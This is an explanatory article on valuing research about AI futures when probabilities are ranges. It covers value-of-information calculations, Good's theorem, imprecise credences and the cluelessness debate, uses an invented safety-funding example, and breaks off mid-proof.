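# The value of research on AI futures when probabilities are ranges

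## How is research valued when each scenario has a single probability?

Value-of-information analysis is a method in decision theory for calculating what research is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice instead of choosing now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the calculation in the 1960s, and health economists now use it to judge whether a treatment needs another trial before a health service adopts it. Funders of work on the risks of advanced AI face a similar choice between paying for a programme today and first paying for research into whether the programme would do any good.

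The standard method requires exactly one probability for every scenario that matters. Many people doubt that the evidence about AI futures supports a single number, and would rather give a range, such as 40% to 60%. Economists call this situation ambiguity. Philosophers use the term imprecise credences for degrees of belief that are ranges because nothing singles out one number. There are several rival accounts of what research is worth to someone with such beliefs, and all of them modify the standard calculation.

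### A programme that may help or backfire

Suppose a funder is considering an AI safety programme. The outcome is worth +100 if the programme helps and −100 if it backfires, for instance by speeding up the systems it was meant to make safer. Not funding it is worth 0 in either case. Let p be the probability that the programme helps, and for now let p = 0.6. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from them, not taken from the literature.

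The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Funding the programme has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20, and holding back has an expected value of 0. A funder who has to choose today and wants the highest expected value therefore funds the programme.

Now suppose the funder has perfect information, meaning that it learns the true state before choosing. With probability 0.6 the news is good, and the funder goes ahead and gets an outcome worth 100. With probability 0.4 the news is bad, and the funder holds back and gets 0. The expected value before the news arrives is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Choosing without this information was worth 20, so perfect information is worth 60 − 20 = 40. No study of the same question can be worth more than 40 to this funder, because a study can at best reveal the true state.

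Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether the programme helps or backfires. A favourable finding then has probability 0.56, because either the programme helps and the study is right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) or the programme backfires and the study is wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). After a favourable finding, the probability that the programme helps rises to 0.48 / 0.56, about 0.857, and funding is worth about 71.4. An unfavourable finding has probability 0.44 and lowers the probability that the programme helps to 0.12 / 0.44, about 0.273. Funding would then be worth about −45.5, so the funder doesn't fund the programme and gets 0. The decision is worth 0.56 × 71.4 + 0.44 × 0 = 40 with the study and 20 without it, so the study adds 20.

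A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing in this example. A favourable finding has probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and raises p to about 0.692, which makes funding worth about 38.5. An unfavourable finding has probability 0.48 and lowers p to 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, where funding and holding back are both worth 0. Following the study therefore yields 0.52 × 38.5 + 0.48 × 0 = 20, the same as funding outright.

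Funding has expected value 200p − 100, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. A funder who starts at 0.6 therefore changes course only if a finding pushes p below 0.5. An unfavourable finding lowers p to 0.5 if the study is 60% accurate, and to about 0.55 if it is 55% accurate. A funder who followed the 55% study anyway would average 15 instead of 20. A sensible funder ignores it, so its value is 0 rather than −5. From 60% accuracy upward, each further percentage point adds 1 to the study's value, which reaches 40 at 100%.

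### Why research must be able to change the choice

Research has value only if some possible finding would lead to a different choice. If the funder will fund the programme whatever the study finds, the study contributes nothing to this decision, even if it moves p a long way. The EA Forum's *Value of information*, a reference page of the effective altruism community, defines the value by how likely the information is to change the decision and how much of an improvement the change would be. For the 80% study, the chance of a change is 0.44, and dropping a programme with an expected value of −45.5 saves 45.5. The product is 20, as before. For perfect information, it is 0.4 × 100 = 40.

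The same calculation works for any number of options and scenarios. Let v(a, s) be the value of option a in state s, let P(s) be the probability of that state, and let e stand for a possible finding. In simplified notation, the formulas that Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, takes as his starting point are:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) v(a, s)

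Value of a study (sample information) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) v(a, s)

Both formulas subtract the expected value of the best option chosen without new information. They differ in what the chooser learns before choosing, which is the state itself with perfect information but only the finding e with a study. A study is worth commissioning if its value exceeds its cost. If the 80% study costs 15 in the same units as the outcomes, the funder gains 5 by commissioning it. If it costs 25, the funder does better to skip it and fund the programme immediately.

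### Good's theorem

None of the studies above, however poor, had a negative value before costs. This follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximises expected value and updates by conditioning. Evidence is free if it costs nothing and leaves the options and their outcomes unchanged. To update by conditioning is to adopt, after learning e, the probabilities one previously held on the supposition that e is true, so the new probability of s is P(s and e) / P(e).

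Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. The horse's chance of winning is one number given a little evidence and another given a lot. On the view Ayer was attacking, both numbers are correct relative to their evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should base a bet on the better-informed one. Before Good, the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey left another in an unpublished note, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

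To prove this, let g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s and e) v(a, s) for each option a and finding e. This is the part of the option's expected value that comes from cases in which the finding is e. Adding these parts over all findings gives the option's whole expected value.

Someone who chooses now picks one option for all findings and gets maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). Someone who waits picks the best option for each finding and gets Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e). Let b be the option that is best now. For every finding, maxₐ g(a, e) is at least g(b, e), because b is still available. Summed over the findings, the value of waiting is therefore at least Σₑ g(b, e), which is the value of choosing now. As Bradley and Steele (2016) put it in *Can free evidence be bad?*, the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum of the averages.

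With the 80% study, the quantities in the proof are these:

| | Favourable finding | Unfavourable finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 48 − 8 = 40 | 12 − 32 = −20 | 20 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Without the study, the funder must choose one whole row, and the better row totals 20. The study lets the funder choose the best entry in each column, for a total of 40.

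In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow draw a comparison with taxes. A government that must impose one tax regime on all fifty American states cannot raise total income above what it would get by giving each state the regime that suits it best, since the uniform regime is at best equally good in each state. They also work through a bet on a horse with the same structure as the programme, where the bettor can win 1, lose 1, or stay out for 0. A free tip never makes the bettor worse off in expectation, even if the bettor thinks the tipster is unreliable, as long as the bettor has some opinion about how unreliable. A study that was wrong four times out of five would be as useful to the funder as the 80% study, because the funder could do the opposite of what it suggested.

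Pettigrew (2024) states in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the gain is strictly positive exactly when there is some chance of a finding after which the option one would have chosen without the research is no longer among the best. The 60% study narrowly fails this test, because funding ties with holding back after an unfavourable finding and so is still among the best options.

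The theorem concerns expectations, so true evidence can still lead to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, a person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so the person plans to stay in. Then they learn that it is either sunny or windy. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. The 80% study carries the same risk. It has a 0.12 probability of leading the funder to reject a programme that would have helped, and a 0.32 probability of preventing a disaster. Each event has a stake of 100, so the study is worth 32 − 12 = 20.

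### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's proof is short because he assumes a lot. He uses Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on which option one chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, where choosing an option can count as evidence about the state of the world.

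The observation must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until he needs it. When asked one last time whether it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. His test was accurate and free, but it used up the match.

The proof also assumes that the decision-maker is certain to update by conditioning and then to maximise expected value, because it credits a person who waits with the best option after every finding. The theorem gives no guarantee to someone who expects to panic at bad news or misread the data. Skyrms reports a result by Paul Graves that relaxes the conditioning requirement. It extends the theorem to observations that shift some probabilities without making anything certain, so long as the person regards the shift as a legitimate way of learning. This means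 that their present probability for a claim, given that their probability for it will be 0.7 after the observation, is also 0.7.

Whatever the research finds must be true, and the possible findings must form a partition, so that exactly one of them holds in any possible world. A study with two outcomes, favourable and unfavourable, meets this condition. Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance at an unmarked clock may not meet it, because the rough ranges one could learn from different positions of the hand overlap.

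Ahmed and Salow use "free" to exclude every cost, including time and lost opportunities. Suppose that waiting for the 80% study reduces the benefit of a successful programme from 100 to 80. A favourable finding then contributes 0.48 × 80 − 0.08 × 100 = 30.4 instead of 40, so the study is worth 10.4 instead of 20, even if it costs no money.

Knowledge that takes no money or time to acquire may still not be free in Good's sense. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel you are reading. Schwarz turns the case into a decision in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A reader is choosing between a detective novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. The reader can first see a plot summary that names the villain. If the unspoiled novel is worth 10, the biography 6 and the spoiled novel 2 (invented figures again), choosing without the summary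 is worth 10. After reading the summary, the best choice is the biography, at 6, so the reader should turn the summary down.

Bradley and Steele conclude that the summary was never free, because knowing the ending directly changes the value of the outcomes. Schwarz instead argues that the possible findings do not form a partition. The reader's enjoyment depends only on not knowing who the villain is, so the novel has the same value under every possible plot. But what the reader learns from the summary includes the fact that they now know the plot, so none of the possible findings covers the case in which they stay ignorant. Both diagnoses lead a funder to check whether the options and their outcomes are the same after the study as before it.

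### From one probability to a set

Every calculation so far has assumed p = 0.6. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support a single probability can instead represent their imprecise beliefs with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. The term is Isaac Levi's, and Bas van Fraassen calls the same thing a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have complete and precise opinions, and who together represent one person's beliefs. In the running example, a credal set might contain every value of p from 0.4 to 0.6.

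To update a credal set on new evidence E, we condition each probability function in the set that gives E a probability above zero. The new credence in a hypothesis H is the set of values Pr(H | E) from these functions. This is pointwise updating, which Bradley and Steele call generalised conditioning. If the 80% study produces a favourable finding, the function with p = 0.6 moves to about 0.857, as before, and the function with p = 0.4 moves to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.727. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes a range from about 0.727 to 0.857.

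Updating still works, and the outcomes and the accuracy of the study are the same as before, but the funder has no single probability for calculating expected values. Iskandar observes that in the standard calculation, a single probability function both ranks the options and supplies the weights for averaging over what the research might reveal. With a credal set, the ranking and the weights can differ from one member to another. Funding has an expected value of 20 at p = 0.6, which makes it better than holding back, but −20 at p = 0.4, which makes it worse. The probability of a favourable finding from the 80% study also falls from 0.56 to 0.44. The funder therefore has no single best choice now whose value could be subtracted, and no single set of weights for the findings. To get one figure for the study's value, the funder needs a further rule for choosing between options whose expected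 values are ranges.

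## Why would beliefs about AI futures be ranges?

A funder who thinks that p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 could pick a single number in that range, such as 0.5, and go back to the standard formulas. Defenders of imprecise credences think that the evidence sometimes doesn't support picking any one number. Their critics think that a best guess is always available and that people do better by using it. Both sides largely agree about how little anyone knows about the long-run effects of work on AI, but they disagree about what a reasonable person should believe as a result.

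### Evidence that points both ways

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni discusses someone who wants to know whether working to pause AI would lower or raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). A pause might give safety research time to catch up with AI capabilities and governments time to prepare. But the pause might come while the leading models are still too different from later, dangerous ones for the extra research to help. Computing power and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause and produce a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Cautious developers might also comply while reckless ones carried on.

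The person considers the incentives of everyone involved, several historical comparisons and the beliefs of well-informed people, but still can't say which effect is more likely. The two effects also don't seem equally plausible to them, as heads and tails do. If forced to answer, they would say that a pause lowers the risk, but that answer feels arbitrary and they wonder why they have to give one.

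Getting from this state of mind to a credal set requires three premises: the evidence is sparse and points in both directions, many precise probabilities fit it about equally well, and adopting any one of them would be arbitrary.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) called situations with this kind of evidence complex cluelessness. There are reasons to expect the unforeseen consequences of one act to be better than those of another, there are reasons to expect the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example was a charity that distributes mosquito nets. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reviews research on one side effect of the charity's work. Some studies find that when fewer children die, parents have fewer children, which offsets the effect of the lives saved on population size. Others find that the fall in births is too small to do so. The studies use different methods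 with different weaknesses, and even if they agreed, it would be unclear whether a larger population is better, since it could strain the environment or speed up innovation. Mogensen thinks that when evidence is this incomplete and equivocal, a rational person's beliefs may be too. There has never been an industry-wide pause on AI to study, so it is hard to deny that the evidence about its effects is like this.

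Sparse evidence doesn't always call for a range, though. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives useful examples, although he rejects imprecise credences. You know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet you should clearly be about 50% confident that it was. But suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga grants that it is natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%, for your confidence that the next object is toothpaste. He also grants that a faster computer or a better brain would not seem to help narrow this range, because the evidence is too unspecific.

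The question about births is easy because odd and even are symmetrical. Under the principle of indifference, we give equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Here there is only one sensible way to do that, but often there are several. In an example from van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and you know nothing else about them. If you spread your credence evenly over side lengths, the probability that the next cube's sides are at most half a metre long is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the areas of the faces, the probability is 1/4, and if you spread it evenly over volumes, it is 1/8. Each number comes from treating the possibilities equally, and nothing you know favours using length, area or volume.

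The same thing happens to a funder who replaces a range with its midpoint. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the programme helps only if two things go right, and that the evidence leaves the probability of each (the second given the first) anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The probability that the programme helps then lies between 0.25 and 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.53. If the funder instead takes the midpoint of each range first and then multiplies, the result is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Funding is worth 6 at 0.53 and −2 at 0.49, so the recommendation depends on whether the funder takes the midpoint before or after multiplying.

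The funder could instead assign a weight to each probability in the range and take the average. DiGiovanni answers that the reasons for different weights will usually conflict, as the reasons about the pause did, so choosing the weights would be arbitrary, just as choosing a single probability would be.

None of this proves that anyone's credence should be a range. Mogensen says he can't prove how widely a rational person's credences must spread, and that his case rests largely on an intuition he expects others to share. Greaves is more tentative, allowing that the orthodox reply, on which everyone settles on some precise credence, might be correct. She also notes that choosing a degree course or a job involves the same kind of conflict between reasons, and most people make those choices without feeling that they have no idea what to do.

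### Why a spread of forecasts is not a credal set

Forecasts about AI differ a great deal, but that spread doesn't by itself make anyone's belief a range. Suppose ten forecasters estimate the probability that the funder's programme helps, and their answers run from 0.4 to 0.6. Each of them may have a precise credence. Elga points out that his view allows for this, since it requires every rational person to have a precise credence but doesn't require people with the same evidence to have the same one.

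A funder who reads the survey doesn't have to take that step. The funder could treat the ten answers as evidence, give more weight to forecasters with better records, and arrive at a single probability of 0.52. The spread also depends on who took part. If an eleventh forecaster answers 0.1, its width grows from 0.2 to 0.5, though perhaps nobody has learned anything new about the programme.

Agreement can mislead as well. If a questionnaire accepted only one number, the person in the pause example would write down something a little above 50%. Ten people in that position could give nearly identical answers, and the survey would record precise credences that none of them has.

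Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability can give a range of dates, which is different from a range of probabilities. A forecaster might say that there is a 10% chance of it happening by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060. The dates are thirty years apart, but the probability given for each is precise. An imprecise forecaster would give a range for the probability itself, such as 5% to 30% by 2030.

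A spread of forecasts can still be evidence for a credal set, depending on why the forecasters differ. If the one who said 0.4 overlooked a relevant study, the funder can discard that answer. If all ten considered the same material but weighed it differently, and the funder can find no fault in any of the weightings, their answers are good candidates for the set. The funder needs to see the forecasters' reasons to tell these cases apart, and tables of survey results usually omit them.

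### Credences that would move easily

A precise credence can be fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought would probably change it. Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that fragility explains the cases that worry Greaves and Mogensen, and that imprecise credences are unnecessary. Lewis contrasts fragile credences with resilient uncertainty. For example, we have no idea whether clicking a button now or a second later will eventually cause a hurricane, but we know that no research will ever tell us, so we can ignore the question. We are also very unsure whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future, but an hour, a week or a decade of work would probably shift our best guess, even if a lot of uncertainty remained.

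In the running example, two funders could both report p = 0.5 today, where funding and holding back are each worth 0, and research could still be worth different amounts to them. One can commission the study that is right 80% of the time, which will move its credence to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. At 0.8 it funds the programme, which is worth 60, and at 0.2 it holds back, which is worth 0, so the study is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30. The other funder faces a question on which no feasible study does better than a coin toss, so its credence will stay at 0.5 and research is worth nothing to it.

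The first funder assigns a probability to each of its possible future credences, which range from 0.2 to 0.8 and have a weighted average of 0.5. This spread differs from imprecision because the members of a credal set have no such weights. An imprecise funder therefore can't average over them and needs a further rule to value the study.

The main practical difference between the two accounts is in how they value research. On Lewis's account, deep uncertainty about a high-stakes question is often a strong reason to investigate it, and the standard formulas can be used to calculate how strong. Lewis prefers the term "value of contemplation" because much of what is missing may be thought rather than facts. A person can know all the relevant facts and still not see how they fit together. If the probabilities are ranges, the same high stakes don't give a single figure for the value of research.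 DiGiovanni goes further and doubts whether research on such questions can be justified at all, because the research itself has uncertain side effects.

A small piece of new evidence can help distinguish a precise credence from a range. DiGiovanni imagines that the person in the pause example gives some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, signed by nearly 34,000 people, and that the number of signatures later rises to 40,000. Somebody who was exactly 50% confident before should now lean slightly towards a pause, but somebody with a range may still be unable to say. In the running example, suppose a finding is 1.1 times as likely if the programme helps as if it backfires. It raises a precise credence of 0.5 to about 0.524, which makes funding worth about 4.8. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 shifts only to about 0.42 to 0.62, which leaves the funder undecided.

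A precise Bayesian can instead explain the indecision as the result of a credence that keeps changing. If every hour of thinking about a pause moves your credence more than 6,000 new signatures would, you will waver both before and after the signatures are added, even if your credence is precise at each moment. So the test separates the two models when we stipulate the credences, but it is much harder to apply to a real person who feels torn.

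### Elga's sure gain

Elga objects that ranges let people turn down free money. He imagines two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You are offered one bet right after the other, and you know this in advance. If you accept both, you gain $5 whether or not H is true.

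Bet A has a positive expected value if your credence in H is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Someone with a precise credence will therefore always want to take at least one of them. If your credence is instead the range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others. Many rules for imprecise credences then treat each bet as optional, so you could decline the first and then the second, and end up with nothing instead of the certain $5 from taking both. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this.

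A funder whose probability p that the original programme would help ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 could lose out in the same way. Suppose a second programme gains 110 if the original one would backfire and loses 90 if it would help. Funding both yields 10 in either case. But the second programme's expected value ranges from 30 at p = 0.4 to −10 at p = 0.6, so the funder may decline each programme in turn and miss a certain gain of 10.

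A defender of ranges could require people to bet as if their credence were the midpoint of their range. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having ranges. If your credence in H ranged from 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to you. It would be odd for evidence to determine an exact price when it is too thin to determine an exact probability.

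Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires in a series of choices. They think it can be reasonable to let your answer to Bet B depend on what you did about Bet A. Elga thinks you have no reason to do that if you care only about money and value each extra dollar equally, but you do have a reason if your credence is a range. Once you hold Bet A, adding Bet B turns a gamble whose expected value varies across the range into a certain gain. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga does not establish his conclusion.

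Mogensen mentions a rule that passes the test. Under this rule, you judge each option by its lowest expected value over the credal set, and you work out your later choices before making the first one. If you take Bet A, you will then take Bet B too, because that guarantees $5. If you decline Bet A, you will also decline Bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50. So you take both. The rule has serious problems, but it shows that someone with imprecise beliefs need not miss out on the $5.

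Elga's argument is therefore better evidence against certain ways of choosing than against having a range. It doesn't identify the right credence for the toothpaste case. It still persuades people in the current debate. Grilo (2026) endorses Elga's conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post that takes its title from the paper it links to.

### Does refusing to guess waste information?

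Lewis thinks that people nearly always have some sense of which probabilities in a range are more plausible. You may feel that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, but that one of these is more reasonable. A credal set leaves out that information. Under many of the decision rules used with credal sets, two options can't be compared if even one probability in the set ranks them differently from all the others.

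Lewis also cites results from geopolitical forecasting. In December 2017 he put a 10% probability on another EU country scheduling a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He had done almost no research on the 27 countries involved. No referendum was scheduled, so his Brier score was 0.02. Brier scores measure how inaccurate forecasts are, so lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would earn 0.5. Across all his questions Lewis averaged about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32. Precise guesses on poorly understood subjects evidently contain some information, and Lewis infers that guesses about the long-term future probably do too.

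DiGiovanni has two main replies. First, a person who gives a range is not choosing a number from it at random, so showing that forecasters beat chance doesn't show that they beat people who give ranges. Second, nobody has checked forecasts about the far future, so it is itself very unclear how far forecasters' skill carries over to them. He also notes that a decision about AI usually depends on many uncertain quantities, so modest imprecision about each can leave the decision's expected value very imprecise.

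The forecasting record seems to be evidence against wide ranges on questions like those forecasters have already answered, such as whether a government will pass some AI law next year. Forecasters have no similar record on questions like how that law would affect the next thousand years, although there is no obvious point between these two kinds of question at which guesses stop being informative.

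The researcher Carl Shulman has a related complaint about an example in which someone is considering a job on DeepMind's AI safety team. The person's credence that taking the job would speed up AI development is a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Shulman called this range suspiciously convenient, because spreading your credence evenly over it gives exactly 0.5 and an expected impact of zero. He also thinks that vaguer credences lead to worse predictions, especially when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps.

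Shulman's objection also applies to the running example, which uses the same interval. But the funder's indecision doesn't depend on the range being symmetric around 0.5. A range from 0.4 to 0.7 also has values on both sides of 0.5, as does every range 0.2 wide whose lower end is between 0.3 and 0.5. A range from 0.52 to 0.72 is entirely above 0.5, so funding has the higher expected value throughout. Shulman can fairly demand that anyone who states a range explain why it lies where it does.

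### Best guesses in the 2026 debate

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited replies to DiGiovanni. He argues, in outline, that comparing two actions' total consequences requires some grounds for thinking one has the higher expected value, and that our picture of the consequences is too coarse to provide them, largely because there may be consequences nobody has thought of. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. The judges included Mogensen and DiGiovanni themselves, so their decision is only weak evidence that the critics failed.

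The essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* defends best guesses by arguing that the evidence may support a precise credence even if we don't know a procedure for arriving at it. Philosophers have no procedure that reliably produces true answers either, and they don't all give up their beliefs. The essay also argues that we should be less confident that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true than that starting a nuclear war would make the world worse.

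One commenter asked why anybody should trust this kind of judgement, when a second person could know all the same considerations and still guess that a nuclear war would turn out for the best. The essay's author replied that the same question applies to trusting past experience, and that the only way forward is to examine the claims themselves. That is a reasonable answer about nuclear war, where one side looks much more credible, but it helps less with a pause on AI, where the person has already examined the claims and still can't tell which side is more credible.

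The essay equates cluelessness with the claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. A funder can have a range of probabilities without making that claim, because research could still give a clear answer. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, a favourable result from the 80% study moves all of it above 0.5, and funding then has the higher expected value under every probability in the range.

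In *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument, DiGiovanni says he feels relatively confused about the premise that we shouldn't always force ourselves to make a best guess, and that he expects criticism of it to be especially productive.

### Where should a range begin and end?

An analyst who decides to use a range still has to choose its ends. One proposal, the chance grounding thesis, is that your credence should cover every objective chance that your evidence leaves open. Mogensen rejects it because of an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which each coin biased towards black has a counterpart equally biased towards grey. The drawn coin could have almost any bias, but your credence that it will land grey side up should be exactly 1/2. Neither Joyce nor Mogensen offers a replacement rule.

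An analyst also cannot play safe by making the range as wide as possible. Lewis describes a credal set for a coin of unknown bias that contains every credence in heads strictly between 0 and 1. However often the coin lands heads, the range stays the same, because for every value between 0 and 1, updating moves some member of the original set to that value. Similarly, if p could be anything strictly between 0 and 1, it could still be anything in that range after a favourable result from the 80% study, so the funder could not learn from this kind of research.

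An analyst can build a range by breaking the question into parts. For the pause, these might include how likely it is that safety research would speed up and how likely it is that reckless developers would comply. For each part, the analyst keeps the values that a careful person could defend on the evidence and writes down the reasons for rejecting the others. Combining the remaining values in every coherent way gives the range for the final question. Forecasters' answers can help at this stage if they come with reasons.

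The ends of a range will still be vague. DiGiovanni compares them to the boundary of a heap of sand, since there may be no fact about whether 0.42 belongs in someone's range, just as no particular grain turns a pile into a heap. Mogensen suggests letting probabilities belong to the range to a greater or lesser degree. Lewis warns that this could undermine the case for ranges, because one could then use the degrees as weights and average the probabilities into a single number.

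Vagueness about where a range ends often makes no difference to the funder's choice today. Ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.42 to 0.58 both leave the funder undecided, because the threshold of 0.5 is well inside each. But a range from 0.49 to 0.69 also leaves the funder undecided, while every probability from 0.51 to 0.71 favours funding, and an analyst is unlikely to have evidence for choosing one of these ranges over the other. DiGiovanni argues that a range with somewhat arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than a single number. That is plausible when the threshold is far from either end, but much less so when the decision depends on a difference of 0.02.

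## What happens to the value of information when the probability is a range?

A funder whose credence is a range can still use the standard formulas, one probability at a time. Each probability in the credal set gives a value for the research, and the lowest and highest of these values form a range. Iskandar calls this range the fixed-measure envelope, because the analyst holds one probability function, or "measure", fixed during each calculation. The funder can find this range without first adopting a rule for choosing between options whose expected values are ranges.

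### Calculating the range of values

Let p lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. As before, the figures for the programme come from arithmetic on invented numbers.

With perfect information, the funder gets 100 if the programme helps and 0 if it would backfire, which averages 100p. Without it, a funder with p below 0.5 holds back and gets 0, so perfect information is worth 100p. A funder with p above 0.5 funds the programme and expects 200p − 100, so perfect information is worth 100p − (200p − 100) = 100(1 − p). The value is therefore the smaller of 100p and 100(1 − p).

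With the 80% study, funding the programme after a favourable finding contributes 80p − 20(1 − p) = 100p − 20. For any p between 0.2 and 0.8, the funder does best to follow the study, so the value of deciding with it is 100p − 20, which is 20 less than with perfect information. In general, a study with accuracy q (for q of at least 0.5) is worth 100(1 − q) less than perfect information, or 0 if that subtraction gives a negative number.

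| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 to 50 |
| 80% study | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 to 30 |
| 60% study | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 |

All three rows peak at p = 0.5, inside the range. An analyst who checked only 0.4 and 0.7 would report that perfect information is worth 30 to 40 and that the 60% study is worthless.

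*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls the value of perfect information the cost of uncertainty. It shows that this value has this triangular shape whenever someone chooses between two options, each of which is best in one of two states. The value is zero at certainty and highest at the probability where the chooser would switch options. Funding the programme is worth 80 at p = 0.9. With a switching point of 0.5, news that raises a funder's probability to 0.9 is worth 80 if the funder started at 0.49 and would have held back, but nothing if the funder started at 0.51 and would have funded the programme anyway. *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) reports a more general proof by Delquié that, under certain restrictions, information is most valuable when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options.

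The peak moves if the stakes change. Suppose backfiring causes a loss of 300 instead of 100. The funder should then go ahead only if p is above 0.75, and perfect information is worth the smaller of 100p and 300(1 − p). This value rises steadily from 40 to 70 as p goes from 0.4 to 0.7, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of the range for p.

The bottom row has zeros where the 60% study can't give the funder a reason to change its choice. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) defines the funder's confidence set as all the beliefs at which every option that is best now would still be among the best. The study is worth nothing when it can't move the funder outside that set. At p = 0.4 the set contains everything up to and including 0.5, and the study moves the funder to either about 0.31 or exactly 0.5. At p = 0.7 the study moves the funder to about 0.78 or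 0.61, where funding is still best. At p = 0.5 both options are best, so the set contains only 0.5, and any study that moves the funder's credence at all is worth something.

### A sensitivity check

Iskandar presents the range of values as a sensitivity check, not a decision rule. It shows how much the standard answer would change if the analyst started from another probability the evidence allows, but not what the research is worth to someone who holds the whole range.

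One reason is that the figures don't all measure the same gain. At p = 0.4, the value of 40 is the gain over holding back, while at p = 0.7, the value of 30 is the gain over funding the programme. A funder that had to act today would choose one of these options, and that choice would stay the same whichever probability in its range we used to evaluate it. If it would hold back, perfect information improves its prospects by 100p, which runs from 40 to 70 over the range. If it would fund the programme, the improvement is 100(1 − p), which runs from 30 to 60. The standard calculation takes the smaller improvement at each p, because someone with that precise credence would already have picked the better option.

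The research's value to the imprecise funder therefore depends on the funder's rule for choosing. Iskandar shows that under the worst-case rule, this value can be higher than anything in the range of values.

The range of values also doesn't show whether one option is best across the whole credal set. Perfect information is worth 31 to 50 to a funder whose p lies between 0.49 and 0.69, and 29 to 49 to a funder whose p lies between 0.51 and 0.71. These ranges are almost the same, but only the second funder has a clear choice. Anyone who reports the range should therefore also say which option is best in each part of the credal set.

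### Why the lowest value is at an extreme

The running example has only two states, so the value is easy to plot at every p. A realistic model may have thousands of states, and its credal set may contain infinitely many probability functions. Iskandar shows that the lowest value of perfect information is still easy to find, because the value of perfect information is concave in the probabilities. A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two points is at least as high as the same mixture of its values at those points. This concavity is a familiar result in statistics, and Iskandar's contribution is to work out what it implies for ranges of values.

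The proof uses regret. An option's regret in a given state is the best outcome available in that state minus the option's own outcome. Funding has a regret of 0 if the programme helps and 100 if it backfires, and holding back has the reverse.

1. The expected regret of an option is a sum of its regrets, each multiplied by a probability. If we mix two probability functions, the expected regret under the mixture is the same mixture of the two expected regrets.

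2. The value of perfect information equals the lowest expected regret among the options. Perfect information secures the best outcome in each state, and the option with the highest expected value is the one that falls short of this by the least on average.

3. Take two probability functions P and Q and mix them with weights w and 1 − w. Let b be the option with the lowest expected regret under the mixture. By step 1, the value of perfect information under the mixture is w times b's expected regret under P, plus 1 − w times its expected regret under Q.

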